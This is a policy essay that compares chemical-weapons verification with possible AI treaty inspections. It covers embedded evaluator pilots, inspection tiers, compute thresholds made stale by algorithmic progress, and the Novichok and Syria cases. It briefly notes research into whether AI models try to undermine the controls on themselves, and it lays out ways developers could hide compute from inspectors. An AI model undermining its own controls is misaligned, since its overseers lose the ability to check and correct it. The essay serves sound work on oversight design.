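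METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Even with good access and a cooperative host, outside reviewers could not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold, a difficulty chemical inspectors rarely have when checking a tonnage against a limit.

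OpenAI followed in November with a narrower programme. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether training encourages this. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

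Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also finds that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, but welcomes it because OpenAI undertook it voluntarily.

These arrangements are more intrusive than any routine chemical inspection, which weakens the claim that AI companies could never tolerate intrusive checks. But the companies chose their evaluators, negotiated the scope and could decline to renew, whereas a chemical company cannot switch to a different inspectorate after an unfavourable report. The contracts are still useful models for facility agreements because they already cover secure workspaces, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

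### An illustrative three-tier scheme

A rough calculation shows how much work a graded system might involve. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the number has presumably grown since. All the counts in this example are round-number assumptions. The scheme uses compute as a first filter and moves a developer to the top tier if its model scores high enough on a test of dangerous abilities.

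| Tier | Who or what is in it | Assumed number | Checks | Inspector-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, or a smaller one with a dangerous test score | 10 | A resident team of six | 13,200 |
| 2 | Other new models above 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 a year | Two people test each model for ten days | 2,000 |
| 2 | Data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents | 50 | Permanent meters, and four visits a year by four people for five days | 4,000 |
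| 3 | Data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents | 500 | A declaration, and a visit to one site in five each year | 800 |

The first row assumes that a resident inspector works 220 days a year, so each team of six provides 1,320 inspector-days. The last row uses eight inspector-days, the average for an OPCW visit to a plant that makes unscheduled chemicals.

The total is 20,000 inspector-days a year, about nine times what the OPCW used for industry inspections in 2024. This would require 128 inspectors, not many more than the OPCW's staff of about 100, though AI inspections would also need engineers to maintain the meters. Ten resident teams would need 60 of the inspectors. The remaining 6,800 inspector-days would need another 68, if each spent 100 days a year on inspections and the rest on travel, training and reports.

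Two-thirds of the inspection effort would go to ten developers, whereas the OPCW devotes just over half of its industry inspection effort to its lowest tier. Even so, a site in the AI scheme's lowest tier would have an 89 percent chance of at least one visit in ten years, compared with 27 percent for a chemical plant in the residual class.

These results depend heavily on the lowest hardware threshold. If there were 50,000 clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, inspecting one in five each year would take 80,000 inspector-days and 800 travelling inspectors. Scher and colleagues would avoid this by making countries move their chips into fewer sites, but that would force many small owners to give up their machines and use them remotely.

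The security firm with the hacking model would enter the second tier if it declared its work honestly and the rule counted DeepSeek's original training. A high test score would then move the firm into the top tier. Six resident inspectors would be too many for a company that might have only twenty employees, so inspectors would need some discretion, as they have at Schedule 2 sites. One resident inspector and a lock on the model's weights might be enough.

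### Secrecy, pay and recruitment

A resident evaluator learns far more than a chemical inspector who stays for up to four days. The secrets are also easier to steal and use, since a model's weights are a finished product that needs only enough chips to run, while a chemical recipe still requires a factory. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their study to methods that could keep models, data and code confidential. The draft by Scher and colleagues bars inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a training site and requires a log of who looked at what.

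Another way to protect secrets is to keep foreigners away from the most sensitive material. In work reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, researchers suggest that each country's safety institute should test the models developed there and that other countries should accept its results. The researchers would also leave simple tests to private auditors and reserve the deepest access for public officials with security clearance. This might satisfy allies, but rivals would have to trust each other's governments, and the lack of such trust is largely why international inspectors exist.

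Pay may be a bigger obstacle to AI inspections than secrecy. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Arms-control bodies usually hire from fields where people have fewer well-paid alternatives.

Paying all 128 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $64 million a year. That would be most of the OPCW's budget, but a small sum for governments that believed AI could cause a catastrophe. The harder problem might be political, since an inspector would earn far more than the diplomats in charge. A cheaper scheme could pay industry rates to the 60 resident inspectors, who would need the rarest skills, and hire technicians and accountants to count chips and check power records.

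The OPCW also limits inspectors' service to seven years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this limit for a loss of experience and advise an AI body to learn from it. Some turnover would be useful in a field that changes every year or two, but an inspectorate could get it by borrowing staff from universities and evaluation groups, without forcing out inspectors who want to stay.

People who move between inspecting companies and working for them create another risk. A resident who hopes for a job at the company may hesitate to write a damaging report. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Rotating residents between companies would keep them from getting too close to one company, but they would then know its secrets while working in a competitor's offices. METR already has agreements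 with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it will have to manage this problem before there is any treaty.

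## Keeping the lists up to date

Inspectors can only apply the tiers that governments have written down, and those tiers go out of date. Chemists discover poisons that aren't on any schedule, and AI developers learn to build equally capable systems with less computing power. The Convention's drafters expected new poisons, so they made the schedules easier to change than the rest of the treaty.

### How a chemical gets onto a schedule

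Amending the Convention's main articles is very hard. It requires a special conference, which meets only if a third of the States Parties want to consider the proposal. A majority of all States Parties must then vote in favour, and a single vote against blocks the amendment. Every country that voted yes must also ratify the change.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* sets out a simpler procedure for the schedules:

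1. Any State Party may send a proposal to the Director-General, who passes it on to all the others.
2. The Director-General has 60 days from receiving the proposal to evaluate its consequences.
3. The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adoption or rejection.
4. States Parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation becomes final.
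5. If even one State Party objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session.
6. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies governments of it, unless the Council or the Conference chooses a different period.

Silence counts as consent, so governments with no opinion cannot delay a change. An objection does cause delay, but it is not a veto, because the Conference must seek consensus but can approve the change by a two-thirds majority of those voting if that fails. If nobody objected and each stage took as long as the rules allow, a new listing would take effect about a year after the proposal.

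Governments can use the same procedure for administrative or technical changes elsewhere in the annexes, which might include changing a declaration threshold. They cannot use it to change the rules for challenge inspections or some of the confidentiality rules.

### The Novichok listing

Former Soviet weapons scientists say that work on the Novichok nerve agents began in the 1970s. Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not try to put them on the original schedules. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) says they held back because naming this new class of agents might have exposed intelligence sources and helped other countries make them.

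In 2009 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published the secret structures of the Novichok agents in a book. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board looked into the subject in 2011 but found nothing it could verify. Russia has always denied developing Novichoks.

On 4 March 2018, a Novichok poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. That June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent and died nine days later. Britain blamed Russia. An OPCW team took its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

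Guatemala and Russia suggested changing the schedules in April 2018, and Russia wanted the Director-General to draft the change. But only a State Party can make a formal proposal, and none made one until October. Two rival proposals then went through the procedure.

| | American, Canadian and Dutch proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Novichoks covered | Two very large families | Seven chemicals from those families, plus one other |
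| Other chemicals | None | Two families of carbamates, which the United States had studied as possible weapons, and a disputed group of 14 chemicals |
| Executive Council | Recommended adoption in January 2019 | Declined to recommend adoption in February 2019 |
| Who objected in April 2019 | Russia | Burundi |
| Conference, 27 November 2019 | Adopted | Adopted without the disputed group |

Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, puts the number of possible molecules in the joint proposal's families at about 300 billion, even without counting some of the permitted variations. Russia complained that many of them might not be very toxic, and that two families might still miss other new agents. Both complaints were reasonable, but including some harmless chemicals in a family imposes little burden if nobody makes them commercially. The Scientific Advisory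 Board found no commercial uses for any of the candidate families it had reviewed.

The Council rejected Russia's package mainly because of the group of 14. The Director-General had found that this group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia offered to merge the two proposals, but the sponsors of the joint proposal refused. In September 2019 Russia dropped the disputed group, and the Conference then adopted both proposals by consensus. The texts in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) are separate decisions, so neither side had to sponsor the other's list.

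This was the first change to the schedules. It took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the joint proposal and more than two years after the attack in Salisbury. Without Russia's objection, the joint proposal could have taken effect about eight months earlier.

### Whether listing spreads knowledge

Governments often raised the risk of proliferation during the talks. A schedule has to identify a chemical precisely enough for companies and customs officers to recognise it, and because it is public, people working on a weapons programme can read it too. When the Director-General asked governments for information about new nerve agents, only Russia publicly acknowledged replying, and it sent scientific papers and patents that were already public.

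The joint proposal's breadth may have reduced this risk. Listing a family of 300 billion molecules does not reveal which ones a weapons laboratory would want, and as Kelle notes, the examples printed in the proposal had not appeared in the open literature on Novichoks. Russia's proposal covered far fewer chemicals in the same two families, so a reader could infer more from it about which ones would be useful as weapons.

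Secrecy also hindered detection and treatment, because laboratories need reference data to recognise a poison and doctors need to know how to treat it. Once the Conference had acted, the OPCW added data on some of the new chemicals to its reference database, and scientists published more on detection and decontamination. The case for secrecy was much weaker after 2009 anyway, because anyone could buy Mirzayanov's book.

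### What the general ban covered in the meantime

The general-purpose criterion had always made Novichoks illegal as weapons, but it did not require anyone to report them. The Salisbury agent was not on any schedule, so a country did not have to declare a laboratory that made it or tell the OPCW about shipments. Inspectors had no routine reason to visit such a laboratory, and the one-tonne national limit on Schedule 1 chemicals did not apply.

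Schedule 2 already covered some related chemicals through a broadly worded family. This would have made little difference to a secret laboratory, because a site has to declare Schedule 2 precursors only in amounts above one tonne a year.

The new duties were not retroactive. Under the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), governments' reports for 2020 had to cover work on the new chemicals only from 7 June onwards. Costanzi and Koblentz add that countries would not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, chemists first developed Novichoks. When the listing procedure is slow, a government has time to remove whatever a new listing might expose.

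The new list was out of date within three months. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that no schedule covered. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April that the new entries left out some known Novichoks. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* argues for adding the missing type to help with inspections and export controls.

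Kelle argues more broadly that no list will ever be complete, and wants States Parties to reaffirm the general-purpose criterion. Extending the list and reaffirming the criterion both seem worthwhile, because a longer list would still miss the next new agent and reaffirming the criterion would not produce any declarations.

### New chemicals designed with AI

AI could greatly widen the gap between known poisons and listed ones. The OPCW's Director-General set up a group of 15 experts under the Scientific Advisory Board to study the technology during 2025. Their report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March and warns that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons may be about as lethal but fall outside current controls. AI tools that predict a molecule's properties could reduce the time and expertise needed to find them.

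The experts cite a study in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model so that it proposed tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity. Turning one of these into a weapon would still take much more work, since someone would have to make the chemical and test whether the prediction was right.

The experts recommend that the OPCW explore using similar tools to map chemicals related to known agents and prepare to detect them. They also want it to list warning signs of AI misuse, such as unusual patterns of requests on chemistry platforms. Because those signs concern people's behavior, they could apply even to chemicals that aren't on the schedules.

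A better map would not necessarily lead to longer schedules. The Novichok listing took 600 days and added four entries. A public list of thousands of suspected poisons would also help anyone looking for a poison, and it would consist mostly of chemicals that nobody had properly tested, like the fourth list that negotiators abandoned in 1989. The OPCW would probably do better to keep most of the map confidential and use it to prepare its laboratories. The general ban would then have to cover a growing number of chemicals that routine inspectors do not look for.

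### How a compute threshold ages

A tonne of a scheduled chemical is as dangerous now as it was in 1993, but a fixed amount of training compute yields more capable models over time because developers keep finding more efficient ways to use it.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *k* each year, then after *t* years a model trained at a fixed threshold will be as capable as one that would have needed *k*ᵗ times as much compute at the start. A threshold left unchanged in law therefore allows more capable models each year.

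Estimates of *k* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 3 in its calculations but cites an estimate of about 6 for modern models. *The Closing Window* (2026), published in August, reports estimates from 3 to 60.

| Yearly factor *k* | Effective increase after one year | After two years | After three years | Time to reach a tenfold increase |
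|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 6 times | 36 times | 216 times | 1.3 years |
| 60 | 60 times | 3,600 times | 216,000 times | 7 months |

The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has applied since August 2025. If *k* is 3, a model trained with that much compute in August 2028 will match one that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP three years earlier, which is well above the threshold in the three American states. To keep covering the same level of ability, the European Union would have to lower its threshold to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP by then. If *k* is 6, it would have to lower it to 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than the compute at which a model normally counts as general-purpose.

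Limits on hardware become outdated in the same way. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let clusters of up to 16 H100 chips go undeclared. A cluster of that size needs about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If *k* is 3, an ability that takes that much compute today will take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and the same cluster could then produce it in about a week. *The Closing Window* warns that compute rules would probably become unworkable if progress continued until a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

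Better data alone will not resolve the uncertainty about *k*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much models improved each year with roughly the same compute, and its highest estimate is 16 times its lowest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may result from developers training at ever larger scales, and that the estimate depends strongly on the scale and on the older method used for comparison. If so, small developers may gain less from new methods than the table implies, and a treaty that capped training runs might make its own threshold go out of date more slowly.

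The price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, usually reflects what a customer pays to run a finished model. It can fall because of cheaper chips, smaller models or a price war between companies, none of which necessarily changes the compute needed to train a model with that ability. Even the cost of training falls faster than the compute needed. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the compute available per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, so if *k* is 3, the cost of training to a fixed ability falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year. A regulator who used the rate at which prices fall as *k* would probably lower the threshold too quickly.

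### Whether the threshold should go up or down

Regulators also have to decide what a compute threshold is for. A threshold that marks a dangerous level of ability should fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to pick out the few most advanced models should rise as those models use more compute. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

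After three years of these trends, a threshold that started at 10²⁵ FLOP would rise to 1.25 × 10²⁷ if it tracked the largest models, but fall to 3.7 × 10²³ if it tracked a fixed ability, with *k* at 3. The first is more than 3,000 times the second. People who agree on all the data may therefore still want to move a threshold in opposite directions, depending on what they want it to track.

For rules about catastrophic risk, the falling threshold makes more sense than the rising one, at least until society has better defences against the ability in question. An ability that could help kill thousands of people doesn't become safer because newer models can do more. Companies that find the rules a burden will prefer the rising threshold, and they can fairly argue that a falling one would eventually cover university projects and small start-ups.

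### Ways to update AI tiers

| Method | Who starts a change | Time to take effect | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article XV procedure | Any State Party | About a year without objections | One objector can send it to the Conference |
| European Union | The Commission | Usually three months after the Commission adopts it | The European Parliament or the member governments |
| Automatic formula | Nobody | Immediate | Nobody, unless governments change the formula |
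| Technical body with a default rule | The body's experts | Perhaps three months | As many governments as the treaty requires |

**The European method** leaves updates to an executive body, the European Commission. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the European Union, where member governments vote, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. Silence counts as consent here too, but a single government cannot force a delay, because the Council needs a large majority to object.

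This is quick, but it works because the member countries had already agreed to share a lawmaker and a court, which a global AI treaty would not have. Under the Act, the thresholds should also reflect the state of the art, which leaves room to argue over whether to raise or lower them.

**An automatic formula** would avoid repeated negotiations. A treaty could, for example, divide its threshold by 3 every year. Companies could plan years ahead, and no government could block the change. But errors would compound. After five years, the threshold would be 32 times too high if the true value of *k* were 6, and more than seven times too low if it were 2. The formula would therefore need a minimum threshold, so that it didn't cover home computers. It would also need regular reviews, which would bring back some of the negotiations it was supposed to avoid.

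**A technical body** could measure progress and set a new threshold each year. Scholefield and colleagues would give this job to government AI safety institutes. Under a default rule like Article XV's, the new threshold would take effect after 90 days unless, say, a third of the treaty's members objected. The body should also be able to start the process itself. In 2018 the OPCW had an expert board and had confirmed a chemical's identity, but it had to wait six months for a government to propose adding it to the schedules.

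Delay matters more for AI than for chemicals. If an update took 600 days, as the Novichok listing did, the effective threshold would rise about sixfold in that time with a *k* of 3, or nineteenfold with a *k* of 6. With a 90-day procedure, it would rise by about 30 percent or 55 percent.

### Speed and consent

Governments have good reasons to want a say in changes to the lists, however. Listing the Novichoks cost industry almost nothing because nobody sold them. Lowering a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP would be hard to call a technical change, because it could bring dozens of companies under new rules or, if training above the threshold were banned, end their main business.

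If a majority could impose such a change, countries with no AI industry could outvote the few that have one. The United States and China would probably refuse to join on those terms. But if every member had a veto, a government whose companies were about to cross the threshold could block the change.

A treaty could let its technical body lower the threshold for declarations by up to a factor of ten on its own authority. Any larger change, or any change to a ban, would need a vote that included the leading AI countries. If *k* is 3, that allowance would last about two years, which is enough time to negotiate the next step. If *k* is 60, it would last seven months, and no treaty procedure based on the consent of governments is likely to keep up.

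An AI treaty would also have to settle which rule applies while a proposed change is in dispute. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the old schedule stays in force until the Conference decides, but the general ban on chemical weapons still applies to unlisted chemicals. An AI treaty based on a compute threshold would have no such ban unless the drafters added one, so a dangerous model just below the threshold would be legal during the dispute. The European Union has a partial remedy, because the Commission can put an individual model in the stricter class regardless of its compute.

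Another remedy is to apply a lower threshold provisionally when experts recommend one, and let governments overturn it later. If the experts were wrong, some developers would lose a few months, which matters in a competitive industry. But if the old threshold stayed in force until governments voted, a developer might publish the weights of a dangerous model, which could not then be recalled. This justifies lowering a threshold provisionally, but not raising one.

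## Cheating outside the declared sites

The tiers apply only to what a country declares, however well governments keep the lists up to date. A government that makes chemical weapons in secret will leave the factory off its declaration, so routine inspections won't cover it. The Convention also allows challenge inspections, which can reach undeclared sites.

### How a challenge inspection would work

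Any State Party can ask the Director-General for an inspection, naming the accused country, the area of concern and the suspected violation. The requesting country can also send an observer with the inspectors. The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both have seats on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if nine other members don't vote to stop it.

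The accused country has to accept the team but can delay it. The two sides may argue for days over the boundary of the site, and the treaty gives the host up to 108 hours from the team's arrival in the country to let inspectors inside. Meanwhile, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site. The inspection can last 84 hours, with as many inspectors as the OPCW can send, and the host can use managed access to protect its secrets.

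In *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker (2002) describes a workshop where 28 experts worked through an imaginary case. The United States suspected a chemical complex because of an intercepted phone call, infrared images of unusual night work, and a doctor who had met one of the workers. The inspection needed 30 people, but the only two airlines flying there had ten free seats each per flight, and the OPCW had no separate budget for the trip. The OPCW had about 200 inspectors then and has about 100 now, so a team of 30 would take nearly a third of its current inspectors.

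No State Party has requested a real challenge inspection in more than 29 years.

### Why nobody has asked

Governments don't publish the requests they decided not to make, so accounts of their reasons are partly guesswork. Events in Syria in April 2018 are a useful test of the usual explanations.

On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on the town of Douma, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, France and Britain fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian government sites, including the Barzah research centre near Damascus. Greengarden (2020) argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead. He repeats the disarmament expert Paul Walker's question of why the United States had not used the challenge procedure if it knew enough to aim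 missiles.

One explanation is that governments want to protect their intelligence sources. A request has to give the grounds for concern, and in Tucker's imaginary case the host might well have identified the worker who talked to the doctor. This is a weaker explanation for Barzah, because the three governments were willing to reveal publicly which buildings they suspected. They could have named the same buildings in a request and withheld most of the details.

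Governments may also fear an inspection that finds nothing, and at Barzah they had good reason to. In November 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections there twice a year. Syria received ten days' notice of the first one and then postponed it, citing security. The inspectors arrived more than five weeks after the notice and did not see every area. In November 2017 another team found no scheduled chemicals in its samples and no activity that broke the treaty. Another clean result in April 2018 would have made it much harder to justify military action.

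That clean result was weak evidence of innocence. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at Barzah, and six years later Syria still had not given the OPCW enough information to close the matter. The discovery suggests that governments were right to worry about how much a brief visit could establish, although it does not prove that the earlier team missed anything, because the chemical could have arrived after the 2017 visit.

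Countries with secret military laboratories could plausibly worry that requesting an inspection would provoke retaliation. Tucker records that the United States accused Iran of violating the treaty, while Cuba accused the United States of doing so at Guantanamo Bay. An American request for an inspection could easily have led to one in return. However, any of the 193 States Parties can request an inspection, and many have little to hide.

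A less obvious obstacle is that a powerful ally can protect a violator from punishment. Russia would have needed 30 other Executive Council members to vote with it to block an inspection of Syria, but it could still protect Syria afterwards with its veto at the United Nations. A government might reasonably decide not to risk its sources and reputation to prove a violation that would go unpunished.

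Governments can also pursue suspicions more quietly. In 2002 the American official John Bolton said that private consultations under the treaty had been useful and that the United States had made several visits at other countries' invitation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*. Some suspicions may have been resolved this way without a formal accusation. In Syria's case, fear that an inspection would find nothing seems the most convincing explanation, and the likelihood of a Russian veto must have made a request even less attractive.

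### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Convention on 14 September 2013, a few weeks after a nerve gas attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. Its declared chemicals left the country in 2014, and other countries destroyed them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 weapons factories Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

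Syria's declaration had many gaps. By the end of 2024 Syria had amended it 20 times, adding a weapons factory, four research facilities and work on six chemical warfare agents. OPCW staff had raised 26 issues with it since 2014 and resolved only seven.

The attacks continued. Greengarden cites researchers who counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war and attributed about 98 percent of them to the government. Since nobody requested a challenge inspection, governments and the OPCW relied on a series of special teams.

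| Team | Its question | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration Assessment Team, from 2014 | Is Syria's declaration complete? | It never was |
| Fact-Finding Mission | Did somebody use a toxic chemical as a weapon? | Yes in some cases, but too little evidence in others |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism with the United Nations, until November 2017 | Who was responsible? | The Syrian government, for several gas attacks |
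| Investigation and Identification Team, from June 2018 | Who was responsible? | The Syrian air force for some attacks, and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack in 2015 |

In its first report, issued in April 2020, the last team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. That July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites behind the attacks. Syria did neither. In April 2021, more than seven years after the false declaration, the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the OPCW.

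After President Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December 2024, the new government let OPCW teams in, and they began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW has information about more than 100 others. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. At another location, near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared before inspectors could account for them.

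The biggest find came in May 2026, when inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents at several undeclared sites. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, counts more than 70 munitions and adds that the teams found ingredients for sarin. A senior official told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Russia's delegate replied that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and that others should check its findings carefully.

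Syria then declared another weapons factory, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights because of a "significant change in circumstances", as quoted in Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* points out that 19 of the 26 issues were still open. The Conference had made an exception that let the Council act before Syria resolved them. The exception sensibly rewarded a government for revealing its predecessor's secrets, but it would be a bad precedent for a government that had hidden the weapons itself.

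### How the facts came out

None of this came from routine industry inspections. Before 2024, investigators identified the attackers using evidence from victims, witnesses, samples and documents, and the Syrian government did not let the team responsible for identifying them into the country. Other OPCW staff compared Syria's statements with one another and with what inspectors saw, which showed that the declaration was wrong but did not reveal where the bombs were.

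Inspectors can apparently know for a decade that a country is lying without knowing where to look. In Syria, the bombs were found after the government changed. Former weapons experts gave interviews, and Syria says it has arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

Britain faced a similar problem after the Salisbury poisoning. Tests had identified the poison, but neither Britain nor any of its allies requested a challenge inspection of Russia. A request had to name a site, and the obvious one was the institute at Shikhany, but a laboratory could remove a small quantity of poison long before the 108 hours ran out. An inspection that found nothing would have strengthened Russia's denials. But by not requesting one, Britain gave up the chance to make Russia either admit inspectors or openly break the treaty.

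### Hiding computing power

A developer could evade an AI treaty by building an undeclared data centre, taking chips out of a declared one, or splitting its work into pieces too small to count. How hard this is depends on how much computing the project needs.

This table assumes that each chip runs at 40 percent of its top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

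| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The largest AI site uses as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes, so it would be much harder to hide than Syria's bombs, which needed no power and could sit in a warehouse for years. It would also be harder to hide than a secret chemical plant, which can be small and look like any other workshop.

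A thousand chips could fit in an ordinary industrial building and would reach the 10²⁴ limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty within a month. A limit of 10²⁶ would be far easier to enforce. Lower limits therefore require better detection, and the problem gets worse as developers learn to do more with less compute.

Chips could also leave a declared site under false pretences. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and its companies write off 3 percent of them as broken each year. If 3,000 of those 30,000 chips still worked and went to a secret site, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three months.

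A treaty could deal with this cheaply by making owners keep broken chips until inspectors had checked them. If inspectors asked to see 50 randomly chosen written-off chips, they would have a 99.5 percent chance of picking at least one that was missing. Chemical inspectors can't make the same kind of check, because a company that claims a chemical evaporated has nothing left to show them.

Splitting the work among companies is harder to stop. Ten companies could take turns training the same model, each using 9 × 10²³ FLOP before passing on the weights. Each would stay below a limit of 10²⁴, but the final model would have received nine times the limit. A treaty can forbid this by counting all the training a model has ever received, as California's law does for a developer's own later training. Inspectors would then have to work out where a set of weights came from, and a company could lie about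 it.

A developer could also spread one training run over ten small buildings. This requires more staff and good connections between the sites, but developers have found ways to train across distant sites while exchanging data less often. Chemical weapons makers can also divide their work, but they have to move dangerous materials between buildings, whereas an AI developer only has to send files.

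Inspectors who found a hidden data centre might not learn what it had been used for. Buried barrels in Syria still contained traces of chemical agents years later, but chips keep no record of past calculations. Within 108 hours a developer could erase its logs, move the weights elsewhere and switch the chips to harmless work such as weather forecasting, but it would struggle to remove 100,000 chips. A challenge inspection would therefore be good at proving that an undeclared site existed, and a treaty should make having one a violation in itself.

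### Automatic inspections

The OPCW Director-General reminded States Parties in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that his staff cannot start an investigation into alleged chemical attacks themselves. They depend on governments to act. An AI treaty could avoid this dependence by making inspections automatic when certain measurements looked wrong. A trigger might be an unregistered building with the power use and heat of a data centre, or a declared site with too much unexplained computing time.

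This would address several of the likely reasons nobody requests challenge inspections. No government would have to accuse another or reveal a source, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass nobody. But a violator's powerful allies could still block punishment.

However, false alarms would be common. Suppose 20,000 industrial buildings used roughly as much power as a data centre, and 20 of them were hidden data centres. If the system flagged 90 percent of the hidden ones and 2 percent of the rest, it would produce 18 correct alarms and about 400 false ones. Inspecting every flagged building, at eight inspector-days each, would take about 3,300 inspector-days, roughly 1.5 times the total for all OPCW industry inspections in 2024.

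Inspectors could first ask for electricity bills, photographs and production records. If these cleared nine out of ten buildings without a data centre and none of those with one, only 58 visits would remain, and inspectors would find a data centre on almost a third of them. Forged records would make the results worse. A rival could also make them worse by deliberately setting off alarms to get its people into a sensitive site. That risk is a good reason to use international inspectors and to let a large majority of members stop an abusive visit, as the Executive Council can.

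A large AI site's power use and heat make it much easier to detect than a chemical plant, but these signs are far less useful for finding 1,000 chips in a factory that already uses several megawatts.

### Spies, serial numbers and whistleblowers

National intelligence agencies could find many large data centres from satellite images of their construction, cooling equipment and power lines. This makes an AI site harder to hide than a chemical plant, but its purpose is easier to disguise because a secret training centre may look exactly like a commercial one. To tell them apart, agencies would have to rely on intercepted messages or informants, which are the sources they least want to expose.

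A treaty could make it easier to share such tips. The OPCW chooses chemical plants for inspection by a random draw, in which governments' proposals can raise a plant's odds of being picked. An AI inspectorate could use confidential tips in the same way, without telling the host why a site was chosen. This only works if inspectors make enough ordinary visits that one more doesn't stand out.

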